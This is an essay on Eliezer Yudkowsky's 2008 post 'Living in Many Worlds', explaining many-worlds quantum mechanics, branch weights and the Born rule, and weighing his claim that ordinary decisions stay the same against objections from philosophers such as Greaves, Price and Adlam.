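# Yudkowsky's "Living in Many Worlds": does the many-worlds interpretation change how we should choose?

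## The essay, its setting and the physics it assumes

"Living in Many Worlds" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, about how people should make decisions if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed this interpretation in 1957. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality, so the world and everyone in it constantly divide into slightly different copies. Yudkowsky accepts the interpretation and argues that it should leave ordinary choices almost unchanged. He posted the essay on 5 June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement that he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

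Yudkowsky wrote the essay in response to reader comments. He had been teaching quantum mechanics on the blog for two months, at roughly a post a day, and some readers were disturbed by the thought of constantly splitting into vast numbers of other people. Others could not see how to plan. They asked whether buckling a seat belt in this world makes it likelier that another self somewhere leaves the belt undone, and whether the careful driver is then being selfish at the other's expense. The question seems to assume that someone, somewhere, has to take each option, so that whoever takes the good one leaves the bad one to somebody else. Bruce (2004) had earlier raised a similar worry in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, a popular book on the interpretation. In a chapter titled "The Terror of Many-Worlds", he warned that every decision must take into account the consequences "not just for one you, but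 for many".

### The series and its readers

The quantum physics series began on 9 April 2008. The essay falls near its end, between "Why Quantum?" (4 June) and "Thou Art Physics" (6 June), which is about how choices can mean anything if physical law controls them. In his guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to teach the subject to students whose textbooks had confused them, to persuade them that nothing in it is mysterious, and to show that many worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence". He also took physicists' slowness to accept many worlds as proof that the ordinary scientific method and correct reasoning from probabilities can lead to different conclusions.

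Many physicists and philosophers reject that verdict, and Yudkowsky, who calls himself a non-physicist in the guide, warned readers that not everyone accepts even his starting point, that the quantum equations describe something real. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* and still calls it controversial, "to put it mildly". In *The minimalism of many worlds*, Wallace (2025) writes that many physicists see the interpretation as "not just unneeded words but unneeded worlds". Its best-known rivals either change the equations, so that all outcomes but one disappear, or add extra variables that pick out a single outcome. Wallace's main complaint is that these rivals work only as toy theories. They can match quantum mechanics for slow particles without electromagnetic radiation, but nobody has satisfactorily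 extended them to quantum field theory, on which most of the predictions of quantum physics rest. He grants that experiments may confirm or rule out the theories that change the equations within a few decades. Little of this affects the essay directly, since Yudkowsky is asking what a person in one branch should do differently if the branches exist.

The post later moved to the community site LessWrong with the rest of Yudkowsky's writing for the blog. An archived copy from May 2025 shows 62 points from readers' votes and 81 comments. It was neither the best liked nor the most discussed post of the week it was published, since the neighbouring "Thou Art Physics" had 153 points and "Timeless Identity", from two days before, had 248 comments. The essay also became chapter 237 of Yudkowsky's book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in Part S, which condenses the physics into fourteen chapters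 and about a hundred pages. In the 2008 guide, the essay comes straight after "Many Worlds, One Best Guess", where Yudkowsky sums up the evidence. In the book, that post closes the part, so readers get the advice on living with many worlds before the case for believing in them is complete.

LessWrong members have returned to the essay as a group at least twice. In the rerun of *Living in Many Worlds*, probably in 2012, one commenter went further than Yudkowsky and said that any sound reasoning that uses many worlds must also work if there is only one world. Another replied that there is no particular reason why it must. When the *Rationality Reading Group* reached Part S in late January 2016, a participant asked whether the essay could be right that the interpretation has almost no practical implications, given quantum immortality. This is the claim that a person should expect to go on experiencing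 forever, since some branch always contains a survivor.

### From one cat to two branches

Physicists describe a particle by its quantum state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each place where the particle might be found. The probability of finding it in a given place is the square of the amplitude's size. A state with amplitude on two or more alternatives at once is called a superposition, which is different from simply not knowing which alternative is real. In his January 2008 essay *Quantum Mechanics and Quarantine*, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan contrasts superposition with a pea that is definitely under one of two thimbles, though nobody knows which.

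The evidence for the difference is interference. When light passes through two slits onto a screen, there are points where the amplitude for a photon (a particle of light) to arrive is 0.1 by way of the left slit and −0.1 by way of the right. The amplitudes add to zero before they are squared, so the screen stays dark at those points. If each photon took only one route, we would square each amplitude first and then add, which gives a chance of 0.01 plus 0.01, or 0.02. Blocking one slit makes the dark points brighter, which is very hard to explain unless both routes contribute.

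Now let a particle be in a superposition of "left" and "right", and build a device that kills a cat if it finds the particle on the left and spares the cat if it finds the particle on the right. This is Erwin Schrödinger's famous thought experiment. Suppose the squared amplitudes are 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. Once the device has run, the state of the cat is

$$\sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{alive}\rangle + \sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{dead}\rangle$$

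where the brackets merely label a state and the numbers in front of them, about 0.95 and 0.32, are the amplitudes.

What happens when somebody opens the box? One might expect a person who sees a weird, blurred, half-dead animal, and since nobody ever has, one might conclude that the description is wrong. Everett's insight, which Wallace reconstructs step by step, was that quantum mechanics gives no reason to expect any such sight. An observer who looks at a definitely living cat ends up in the state of seeing a living cat. An observer who looks at a definitely dead one ends up seeing a dead one. And the basic equation of the theory is linear: each part of a sum develops just as it would if the other part were not there. So the observer who looks at the cat in the superposition must end up in this state:

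$$\sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{alive; sees alive}\rangle + \sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{dead; sees dead}\rangle$$

The observer is now part of the superposition. Each of its two parts is ordinary, with a cat in a definite state and a person who sees no blur and has a definite belief about the cat.

Many textbooks add a step, the collapse of the wave function, in which one of the two parts vanishes at random. Believers in many worlds leave that step out. In the post *Collapse Postulates*, Yudkowsky defines their view as the claim that the laws known to govern microscopic events govern events of every size, without alteration. On this view, the extra worlds follow from those laws unless someone adds a rule to remove them.

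The two parts of the photon's state could cancel each other on the screen, but the two parts of the cat's state never do because of decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings stops the parts of a quantum state from interfering. Egan explains it with a stray particle that meets the photon and flies off to the left or right depending on which slit the photon came through. There are now two separate events, "photon here, stray gone left" and "photon here, stray gone right", and for separate events we add probabilities rather than amplitudes, so the dark stripes disappear. An experimenter who caught the stray particle could in principle bring them back, but not once it has escaped into the wider world. A cat meets countless stray particles. It disturbs air and light and, very slightly, pulls on everything around it by gravity, so the room, the street and before long the planet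 differ depending on whether the cat lived.

From then on the total state contains an Earth on which the cat lived and an Earth on which it died. Each follows the usual laws and has no noticeable effect on the other. A "branch" or "world" here is just a part of the total state that behaves this way. Branching doesn't require a laboratory or a mind. Wallace's everyday examples are an electron in a fluorescent lamp, whose position determines whether the light flickers, and a cosmic ray that does and does not strike a strand of DNA. Such splitting happens countless times a second all over the Earth. It is gradual, so there is no exact moment when one world becomes two. Wallace also denies that there is even an approximate fact about how many branches exist, because describing the same state at a finer scale may turn a hundred branches into ten thousand.

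A branching world has one past and many futures, and so does a person in it. The physicist Lev Vaidman uses himself as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026). The Lev of 2026 shares his memories with exactly one Lev of 2020 but with many Levs of 2030. Vaidman thinks he will correspond to all of these future Levs, and he considers it meaningless to ask which one he will be.

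### Branch weight, the Born rule and expected value

The two branches of the cat experiment are equally real but differ in weight. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, which is 0.9 for the branch with the living cat and 0.1 for the other, and the weights of all branches add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this quantity "measure of existence". Observers cannot feel the weight of their branch, so the world seems no dimmer or thinner to the person with the dead cat than to the person with the living one. When a branch divides, its weight divides among the new branches. If both observers open a second box of the same kind, there are four branches: one with two living cats and a weight of 0.81, two with one living cat and a weight of 0.09 each, and one with two dead cats and a weight of 0.01.

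The Born rule equates the probability of seeing an outcome with its weight, and experiments support it extremely well. Someone who opened a great many of these boxes could expect to find about nine cats in ten alive. If there is only one world, the rule means that the odds are nine to one that the cat will be found alive. If there are many worlds, both outcomes happen, and it is much less obvious what a probability of 0.9 would be a probability of. Yudkowsky's guide lists this as an open problem and the last serious mystery in quantum physics, which is a notable gap in a series meant to end the mystery. Philosophers still dispute whether and why the weights should guide anyone's choices.

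Standard decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses probabilities to calculate an act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a stranger offers a bet on the first box that pays ten dollars if the cat is alive and costs fifty if it is dead. The bet's expected value is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 dollars. Refusing is worth nothing, so a person who maximizes expected value and values every dollar equally should accept. If many worlds is true, accepting is certain to leave one future self ten dollars richer and another fifty dollars poorer. The arithmetic is the same provided that the weights replace the probabilities, and Yudkowsky's advice to carry on as before relies on that substitution.

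### Where the slogan comes from

Yudkowsky answers his worried commenters with a maxim he calls Egan's law: "It all adds up to normality." The words come from the end of Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992). In a longer passage, collected in Goodreads' *Quarantine Quotes*, Egan makes the same point: "The truth itself changes nothing." He writes that familiar reality stays familiar however grotesque its underpinnings turn out to be, and that the ground became no less solid when Ernest Rutherford showed that atoms are mostly empty space.

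The novel is an odd source for the motto, because its physics is not that of many worlds. In the novel, a special structure in human brains makes the wave function collapse. The hero, Nick, gains the power to suspend the collapse, spread out into many versions that each try something different, and then collapse into the version that succeeded, while the rest cease to exist. Egan (2008) explained in *Quarantine essay*, a newsgroup discussion, that Nick could throw a pair of dice and guarantee himself two sixes. Nobody can do that in a many-worlds universe, because every version of Nick would go on living with whatever dice he had thrown.

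Egan never believed the premise and chose it for its consequences in the story. In his account of the book's errors, he adds that Nick's feats would fail even if brains did cause collapse. Every air molecule and speck of dust that a spread-out Nick disturbed would respond in its own way to what he was doing, and the resulting decoherence would leave him unable to steer towards the outcome he wanted.

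Egan's later story "Singleton" is closer to Yudkowsky's subject. A reader in the same discussion summarized it as being about a character who despairs at the idea that no decision means anything without collapse, and who invents a device in response. Egan corrected the reader's account of the device, which shields an artificial mind from its surroundings until the mind has finished making a choice, and doesn't collapse anything. If the inventor's robot daughter threw two dice, she would still split into versions who saw every possible result. But if she were asked to choose a number between 1 and 12, she would choose the same one in every branch.

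On LessWrong the maxim has grown into a general rule about explanations. The site's wiki entry first applies it to science, where it is hard to dispute, since any new theory has to predict the falling apples and blue skies that everyone already sees. The entry then extends what it calls a weaker form to ethics, where a moral theory should generally end up explaining why one shouldn't eat babies, not recommending it. Yudkowsky needs something like both versions, since his readers had asked him what to do and how to feel as well as what they would observe.

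## Yudkowsky's case that ordinary choices stay the same

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a run of short remarks and never set the argument out in order. Put into steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A new theory of physics must recover what the old one got right. Apples did not stop falling when Einstein overthrew Newton's account of gravity.
2. Deciding has nothing to do with branching. A rock, which decides nothing, splits as much as a person does.
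3. Branches do not affect each other, so a choice made here does not have to balance an opposite choice elsewhere.
4. Branches outside a person's future are like the twelfth century. Horrible things happen in them, and nobody here can do anything about it.
5. A 90% chance of something and its happening in 9 out of 10 worlds call for the same decision, "almost always".
6. Very unlikely branches deserve attention only in proportion to how unlikely they are.

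He concludes that people who learn about many worlds should go on choosing as they did before.

### What has to add up to normality

The first step is about what people observe, but the conclusion is about how they should act. Someone who learns that a child is asleep behind a wall may have a reason to stop hammering on it, even though the wall looks the same. Why couldn't the existence of other branches give people new reasons in the same way?

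A philosophy student who posts as Esar pressed on this gap in the LessWrong thread *Adding up to normality*. Esar had been wondering whether many worlds undermines free will, and several people had answered that it could not do so even in principle, because of Egan's law. What would the law have to mean for that answer to work? Esar's strict reading is that every true sentence of ordinary language must have a true counterpart in any true theory. If *n* is ordinary language and *t* is the theory, then

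$$\text{for every sentence } a \text{ in } n \text{, there is an } \alpha \text{ in } t \text{ such that } a \text{ if and only if } \alpha$$

So if the apple is green, the theory must contain a matching true statement, perhaps about the wavelengths of light the apple reflects. And if people do choose freely, no discovery in physics could overturn that. On the looser reading, the law is a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, we should prefer the theory that preserves more of what people already believed.

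The strict reading looks false, because a stick half under water seems to bend and, according to a good theory of optics, it doesn't. Other people in the thread replied that "normality" means only past observations, and that the theory still has to explain why the stick looked bent. Esar thought this made the law nearly trivial. If a theory only has to preserve appearances, it can explain why people seem to choose freely while implying that they don't. The rule of thumb doesn't solve this problem either, because a preference for theories that preserve things can't show that a particular theory preserves free will or anybody's reasons for wearing a seat belt.

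Esar seems to be right about this. Yudkowsky needs a further premise to get from observations to conduct. The premise is roughly that what people ought to do depends only on what their acts will bring about and with what probability, and that many worlds changes neither. The other five steps make most sense as a defence of that premise.

A March 2020 LessWrong post offers a more modest defense of the conclusion. It compares the believer in many worlds to an airline passenger who learns, at 35,000 feet, that planes do not fly for the reason he thought they did. He shouldn't panic, since something is evidently keeping the plane up. Likewise, people who change their minds about a deep question should keep acting much as before while they think it over. One commenter pointed out that this is practical advice, separate from the claim about observations. The commenter thought it quite possible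 that ethics depends on what exists, but considered the connection too complex and doubtful to guide daily life.

Yudkowsky ends in a similar spirit. He tells readers who are considering some strange belief or plan, and whose grasp of the physics is at all shaky, "Don't." This is sensible, but it assumes that carrying on as normal is safe. Another commenter on the 2020 post imagined a conservationist who has spent years protecting wildlife for the animals' sake, then hears that most wild animals live short, horrible lives. That person may have good reason to stop. The advice also doesn't settle what people should do once they have finished thinking about many worlds.

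### Choosing and splitting

Yudkowsky argues that decision and decoherence, the process by which worlds split, are "entirely orthogonal concepts". Worlds split all the time, no more when someone makes a choice than when they take a breath. A decision can feel like a fork where the world divides and one self goes each way, but that fork is imagined. People imagined alternative outcomes for centuries before quantum mechanics, and they would do so even if there were only one world.

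Choosing one option therefore does not leave the other to another branch. A driver who wants to survive the journey will want the same thing in almost every branch that grows out of this moment, and will buckle up in almost all of them. Her choice does not affect branches that split off earlier. If anything, readers who worried that choosing well was selfish towards their other selves had the effect backwards. Suppose a driver is so absent-minded that branches with 1% of tomorrow's weight contain an unbelted version of her. If she forms a firmer habit that cuts the figure to 0.1%, she has made her unbelted selves rarer.

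Yudkowsky's "almost every branch" leaves room for exceptions. He accepts that people in some worlds will happen on a different line of thought and choose differently, but he dismisses these cases as "normal exceptions". A LessWrong series on the ethics of many worlds gives them more weight. Its first post, *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse*, accepts that many worlds can leave decision theory unchanged, but a later post argues that deciding and branching are related. It notes that Wallace also traces branching to chaotic processes, in which small differences grow into large ones. Some cognitive scientists model the brain as a system where chaotic processes can occur, and thousands of cosmic rays pass through every human body each second. Chance events outside the head also affect which arguments and information a person meets before deciding. When two options are about equally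 attractive, any of these influences could tip the choice.

This is plausible, and it rules out the claim that decisions and splits never coincide, but how often they do is unknown. According to the same post, decisions might vary wildly between branches, but more likely they stay close to the one actually taken. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds if decisions do vary, because a cosmic ray could also tip a close decision in a single world, and nobody thinks that this possibility makes deliberation pointless.

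A branch can exist and still have negligible weight. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined a computer whose error correction fails only if cosmic rays flip 200 separate registers, each with a probability of one in 10¹². The chance of a wrong answer is then one in 10²⁴⁰⁰. Branches with the wrong answer exist, but engineers needn't worry about them.

Griffes (2019) raised a more general form of this worry in *If physics is many-worlds, does ethics matter?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Griffes assumed that for every decision he had made, there was a version of him who had chosen otherwise. If everything that can happen does happen somewhere, then wanting to be in a part of reality where things go well looks like self-interest, and it is hard to see what altruism achieves. Jeff Kaufman asked in reply whether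 Griffes was confusing a choice with a quantum split. Another commenter said that if you prefer the door on the right, most of your selves will probably go through it.

Griffes answered that he did not need all choices to be equally common. He was concerned that some fixed distribution of branches will exist and that nobody inside it can alter it. By then he had also granted that this might really be a question about determinism.

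Yudkowsky took up that question in *Timeless Control*, posted two days after the essay. He separates controlling the future from changing it. A lamp can be off at 7:00 and on at 7:02, but nobody has ever seen the lamp-at-7:02 change from off to on. If control meant altering a single moment of time, nobody would control anything, whatever the physics. People can determine what a later moment contains by being among its causes. Even if the state of the universe at 6:30 fixes everything that follows, it is still true that the water would not have spilled if the glass had not dropped.

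Yudkowsky also argues that a settled future doesn't cancel a choice, just as a settled past doesn't. If someone rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30, the rescue can no longer be changed by 7:30, yet nobody concludes that the rescuer had no choice and deserves no praise.

In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that a good person makes the multiverse better only in comparison with an imaginary multiverse containing a worse person, and nobody gets to choose between the two. That is a fair description, but it applies equally to a single deterministic world, so any problem it raises for ethics comes from determinism rather than from branching.

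The philosopher Alexander Pruss raises a problem that many worlds might create for the agent-centred parts of ethics, which concern what I myself do rather than how much good or harm there is overall (*multiverse interpretations of quantum*, 2021). Suppose I am deciding whether to comfort or insult someone who is suffering. If I continue into all the branches, I will act well in some and badly in others, whatever I decide. If the people in the branches are new people, I will do neither, and my descendants will do both. Nobody could then be sure of keeping a rule such as "never insult the suffering" in every branch. Pruss says both actions will occur "no matter what", which is stronger than the physics of brains clearly supports for decisions that aren't close, though tiny branches probably do contain very odd behaviour. A believer in many worlds can no longer hope for a perfectly clean record,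 but comforting the person remains the right thing to do in each branch where the question comes up.

### The generalized past

Yudkowsky compares the terrible suffering in some branches to the horrors of the twelfth century, which he says are not our responsibility because they have "already happened". He suggests treating every world outside one's future as part of a "generalized past", and tells the reader to live in their own world.

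On Yudkowsky's view, a person is responsible for all the branches that grow from now on, but not for those that separated earlier. One reader asked how this squared with an earlier post, in which Yudkowsky had brought up other selves dying of cancer as a reason to think about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He replied that some of the reader's *future* selves would suffer the same fate, and that these were within the reader's control and responsibility.

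Griffes found the passage "a little deflating" coming from someone who so often urges people to save the world, since on this view they can save only their part of it. Another commenter, Moses, replied that everyone is in this position anyway. He argued that no one can help everyone even in their own future, and that learning of more people we can't help does not weaken the reason to help those we can.

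That seems a good answer as far as helping goes. But the comparison with the twelfth century assumes that things we cannot affect have no bearing on what we should do, and a commenter called wedrifid attacked that assumption in the 2012 rerun thread. Another commenter, asr, had said that it should be possible to justify any course of action without believing in parts of the universe that nobody can observe. Wedrifid offered a counterexample in which a stranger accelerates away from you until nothing you do can ever reach him. He has taken someone you love with him and left behind someone he loves. Each of you can treat your guest kindly, at a small sacrifice, or exploit them for a small gain. You will never find out what he did, but you know enough about each other to predict each other's choices.

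This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two people each do better by betraying the other, yet both do worse if both betray. Say that kindness costs the host 1 compared with exploitation and is worth 10 to the person far away:

| | He is kind | He exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **You are kind** | 9 each | you −1, he 10 |
| **You exploit** | you 10, he −1 | 0 each |

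Whatever he does, you get 1 more by exploiting. But if he reasons as you do, and each of you can foresee the other's choice, you will both choose the same thing and get either 9 each or nothing. Wedrifid concluded that people who stop counting the stranger as real once he is out of sight will mistakenly exploit their guest.

Asr said he would be kind too, but out of decency, not because of any bargain. He also doubted that such agents are possible, arguing that no program can predict in general what another program will do. Wedrifid answered that the prediction is difficult but not impossible. This is surely correct, since a theorem about all programs does not make it impossible to predict a particular one. Asr made a better point when he said that his judgement of the stranger when they parted is what counts, and that he could not see how a decision he made afterwards would be evidence of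 anything.

Another commenter objected that the example was about relativity and had nothing to do with many worlds. That objection is fair, since Wedrifid built the case to refute a general claim about unobservable things and said that all his own decisions could be justified with a single world in mind. The commenter also argued that with branching, both people make both decisions, so any policy wins in some branches and loses in others, and nobody can call it a mistake. This argument goes too far, because it would also stop us from criticizing people for driving drunk.

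Yudkowsky cannot easily dismiss the example, because he later defended a decision theory that gives similar advice. *Timeless Decision Theory* treats the person deciding as a computation whose result may be correlated with the results of other computations, and it recommends mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. On this later view, the lack of causal contact between branches is not enough to make the other branches irrelevant.

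G Gordon Worley III, in a reply to Griffes, proposes something like a bargain across branches, in which you do a little of what people in other histories would want, where this requires almost no sacrifice, and expect them to do the same. A suitable partner is hard to find. A self who split off last week is easy to predict but already wants nearly everything you want, so there is little to exchange. Someone with very different wants would have more to offer, but you would find it far harder to predict what they would do. Such a trade might still make sense, but the proposal gives ordinary people no obvious reason to change their plans.

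### Unlikely branches

If branch weights can stand in for probabilities, the branches in a person's future count only in proportion to their weight. A lottery ticket that costs a dollar and has one chance in a hundred million of winning fifty million dollars has an expected loss of 50 cents. A buyer who picks the numbers with a quantum random device can be certain that some future self will be rich, but the expected loss is still 50 cents because that self's branch has a weight of one in a hundred million.

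Yudkowsky thinks our brains can't scale feelings to match a world's weight. Nobody can enjoy a pleasant prospect at a hundred-millionth of full strength. He therefore proposes a rule for worlds with less than a trillionth of the weight in one's future. Before thinking about such a world, a person must roll a ten-sided die until a 9 comes up twelve times in a row. They may then think about it for one minute before they have to start rolling again.

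The probability that any given twelve rolls are all nines is one in 10¹². The average wait is slightly longer than 10¹² rolls, because a run that breaks off has to start from nothing. Let *E*ₖ be the average number of rolls needed for *k* nines in a row. To get there you first need *k* − 1 nines in a row, then one more roll, and nine times out of ten that roll sends you back to the beginning:

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + 0.9\,E_k, \quad\text{so}\quad E_k = 10\,(E_{k-1} + 1)$$

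This gives 10 rolls for one nine, 110 for two, 1,110 for three and 1,111,111,111,110 for twelve. At one roll a second without stopping, twelve would take about 35,000 years.

The rule allows more thought than a weight of one trillionth warrants, since one minute in 35,000 years is about one part in 18.5 billion, more than fifty times a trillionth. This hardly matters, because Yudkowsky only wanted people to feel how small the number is. More seriously, the die ignores the stakes, which expected value takes into account. If all eight billion people alive would die in a branch with a trillionth of the weight, the expected loss is 0.008 lives, the same as from a 0.8% chance of killing one person. Most people would give that more than a minute's thought. They should give it the same thought if there is only one world and the trillionth is an ordinary probability, so the example counts against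 the die, not against Yudkowsky's claim that many-worlds doesn't change the decision.

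## Whether branch weights can do the work of probabilities

Yudkowsky's step from a 90% chance to nine worlds in ten depends on treating branch weights as probabilities. To see how much hangs on this, imagine a ticket on the cat in the box that costs 20 dollars and pays 100 if the cat is dead. The branch with the dead cat has a weight of 0.1. If weights work like probabilities, the ticket's expected value in dollars is

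$$(0.1 \times 100) - 20 = -10$$

and it is a bad buy. But both outcomes will happen, and the future self who finds a dead cat is as real as the one who finds a living cat. If the two branches count equally, the expected value is

$$(0.5 \times 100) - 20 = +30$$

and the ticket is a bargain.

The gap widens with repetition. Suppose someone buys tickets on ten such boxes, and each box produces exactly two branches. The buyer comes out ahead in 968 of the 1,024 resulting branches, the ones with at least three dead cats, but the combined weight of those branches is only about 0.07. Experimental results match the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have used this to argue against many worlds, assuming that believers have to count branches. Believers can reply that they use weights instead, but then they need to explain why anyone should.

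### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch published the best-known answer in 1999, and Wallace later spelled out its hidden assumptions. Deutsch defines probabilities by how a rational person would bet. If you value equally getting 20 dollars only in the branches where a particle's spin is "up" and getting 10 dollars in every branch, by definition you give "up" a probability of one half. Deutsch then tries to prove that a rational person's bets must match the branch weights.

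The argument starts with a cat in a box, where the "alive" and "dead" branches each have a weight of 0.5. A buyer can choose a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the cat lives or one that pays 100 dollars if it dies. Either ticket leaves one future self with 100 dollars and another with nothing, in branches of equal weight. A buyer who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer either ticket, so the two outcomes must count equally.

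Now go back to the original box and add a machine. If the cat lives, the machine makes a further quantum measurement with nine equally weighted results. This divides the amplitude of the living-cat branch, √0.9, by 3, which gives √0.1, the same as the amplitude of the other branch. The state becomes

$$\sqrt{0.1}\,\big(|\text{alive}, 1\rangle + |\text{alive}, 2\rangle + \dots + |\text{alive}, 9\rangle + |\text{dead}\rangle\big)$$

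There are now ten branches of equal weight, which all count equally by the first step. The cat is alive in nine of them, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it is alive.

Finally, nobody's winnings depend on the machine. If a rational buyer does not care whether it is switched on, the odds must also be 9 to 1 when it is off. Those odds match the Born rule, so the ticket again has an expected loss of 10 dollars.

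The argument depends most on its last step. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, discusses this step under Wallace's name for it, Measurement Neutrality. It assumes that a rational person doesn't care how a measurement is carried out, provided that the state, the quantity measured and the prizes are the same. Wallace's later proofs rely on a similar assumption, branching indifference, which says that extra branching doesn't matter in itself if it leaves the rewards unchanged. Someone who counts branches can accept the first two steps and still reject the third, although both assumptions sound harmless because few people care how a measuring device works as long as it works. The machine matters to this person because the cat lives in nine branches out of ten with it on, but in one out of two with it off. Greaves points out that telling them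 the machine is irrelevant assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

Greaves has a better reply to the branch counter: branches have no definite number. A slightly different way of dividing the total state into branches can greatly change how many there are without changing the total weight of each outcome. Much branching also involves continuous quantities such as position, which do not come in separate units. Wallace, who also denies that branches have a definite number, added in 2026 that there is no reason to expect even the ratio between two outcomes' branch numbers to approach a fixed value as the description gets finer. The +30 therefore depended on the false assumption that opening the box produces exactly two branches, and the branch counter has no better figure to replace it.

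In work published in 2021, the philosopher Simon Saunders nevertheless revived a form of branch counting. He divides the quantum state into very fine parts, called microstates, so that the number of parts belonging to each outcome is proportional to the outcome's Born-rule weight. The living cat then gets nine parts for every one that the dead cat gets, and the ticket again loses 10 dollars. This shows that counting and weighing needn't conflict. But it may not give an independent reason to go by weight, because someone who doubted that weight matters could ask why those are the right parts to count.

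### Caring about future selves

Probability normally measures uncertainty, but a believer in many worlds who knows the quantum state seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves accepts this. On her view, the person about to open the box should be certain of seeing a living cat and also certain of seeing a dead one, though no single future self will see both. She argues that decision theory still applies because a person with many actual successors, like a person with many possible ones, has to weigh the interests of different future selves against one another.

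Greaves's example is a form you can sign before a spin measurement. If you sign, the "up" successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and the "down" successor gets chocolate. If you don't sign, nobody gets anything. If the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, you should sign when "down" has the greater weight, because a branch's weight measures how much you should care about the successor in it. All the successors are fully real, but she thinks it is reasonable to say there is more of the heavier ones.

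Greaves doesn't think the Deutsch-Wallace argument can force a doubter to care about future branches in proportion to their weights, but she is willing to accept that rule as basic. She compares it with ordinary self-interest. If a person is just a chain of physically and mentally connected stages, we can ask why the present stage should care about the later ones. There may be no answer except that creatures who didn't care died out, but most people still save for retirement.

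Other defenders try to restore the uncertainty. In a thought experiment by Vaidman, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill and is moved to room A or room B according to a quantum result, so that a copy of him wakes in each room. After waking but before opening his eyes, each copy can sensibly wonder which room he is in. The philosopher David Albert objected that this uncertainty comes too late to guide a bet made before the experiment. Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman answered that all the copies would want the same bet, so the earlier experimenter, who cares about them all, can place it on their behalf. That seems a fair reply, but Vaidman still has to postulate that the copies should treat branch weights as probabilities.

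The physicist Sean Carroll also relies on this kind of uncertainty. He and Charles Sebens argue that a person's confidence about which branch they are in shouldn't depend on what happens in irrelevant parts of the universe, and they derive the Born rule from that. Carroll's answer to the practical question, that life goes on largely as before, is close to Yudkowsky's.

### What the critics say

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, argues that many worlds gives people something new to care about, which is how good and bad outcomes are spread over the branches. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg, and he accepts the small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy and leave a legless twin in another ward. He is much less happy with this plan, even when he hears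 that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

Price says that in a single world we can disregard an unlikely victim because he probably won't exist. If many worlds is true, the victim certainly exists, and his branch's low weight doesn't make his pain less real. Someone who thinks about their future selves as a group might reasonably refuse to let any of them fall below a decent minimum for modest gains to the others. The same person might buy lottery tickets, because most of their future selves lose very little and one is sure to be rich. Neither policy maximizes expected value, but Price considers neither irrational.

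Greaves replied that everyone who benefits from a many-worlds bet is the bettor, as in an ordinary gamble, whereas fairness concerns different people. Price doesn't think this matters, since decision theory has never required that the outcomes happen to the person who chooses. A dying person, for example, can have rational preferences about a future they won't see.

Price is right that rationality alone doesn't forbid these preferences, but the decent minimum is unworkable as a way to live unless it makes some use of weight. If you cross the road to buy a newspaper, a bus hits some successor, and the rest gain very little. Staying at home has its risks too, so a person who followed the rule strictly could hardly do anything. Price could exempt branches of tiny weight, but then weight would decide which victims matter, which is what he objected to.

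A milder version of his point still holds. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which recommends caring about branches by weight, describes a choice between two equal dangers in which belief in many worlds might change a person's preference. In a medical version, two treatments each have a 50% success rate, so their expected value is the same. A quantum event decides whether the first one works, while the second depends on a fact about the patient's body that is already settled but unknown. The first treatment will certainly leave some successors alive and others dead. The second will save nearly all of them or nearly none. A patient who wants to be sure that at least one successor survives may prefer the first, and one who can't bear the thought that any successor will die may prefer the second.

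Hal Finney, a computer scientist, drew a different practical lesson, recorded at the end of the online thread "Ethics in Many Worlds". He suggested that risk-averse people who accept many worlds should move closer to maximising expected value. A cautious person might refuse the earlier bet on the living cat, which wins 10 dollars or loses 50, for fear of the loss. But if both outcomes are certain to happen, that person knows the spread of results in advance and has less of a gamble to fear.

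This works only for people who dislike risk as such. Most caution about money arises because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Suppose a person has $60 and values every doubling of wealth equally. Winning would leave them with $70 and losing with $10. Measured by the natural logarithm of their wealth, accepting the bet scores about 4.05 and refusing it about 4.09. They should refuse whether there is one world or many, because the self with $10 is just as poor either way. Finney and Price also reach opposite conclusions from the same premise. If all the outcomes are real, one person may stop worrying about the bad ones and another may start to worry about them more.

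Adlam (2015) argues in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* that even if the Deutsch-Wallace argument succeeds, it shows only that people should act as if the weights were probabilities. It doesn't show that they should believe what they would believe if the weights really were probabilities. This matters because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of tallies, such as 90 living cats in 100 boxes. If many worlds is true, every possible tally occurs in some branch, including 10 living cats in 100, and the scientists in that branch will wrongly conclude that quantum mechanics is false. If a low weight means only that we should care less about a branch, it gives us no reason to think we aren't in a misleading branch like that one.

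Greaves thinks a rule for how much to care about each branch can support the usual use of evidence, on an account of confirmation that she calls plausible but not self-evident. Adlam's objection could undermine people's reasons for accepting many-worlds, but it doesn't directly affect the advice in "Living in Many Worlds", since Yudkowsky is addressing people who already accept the theory.

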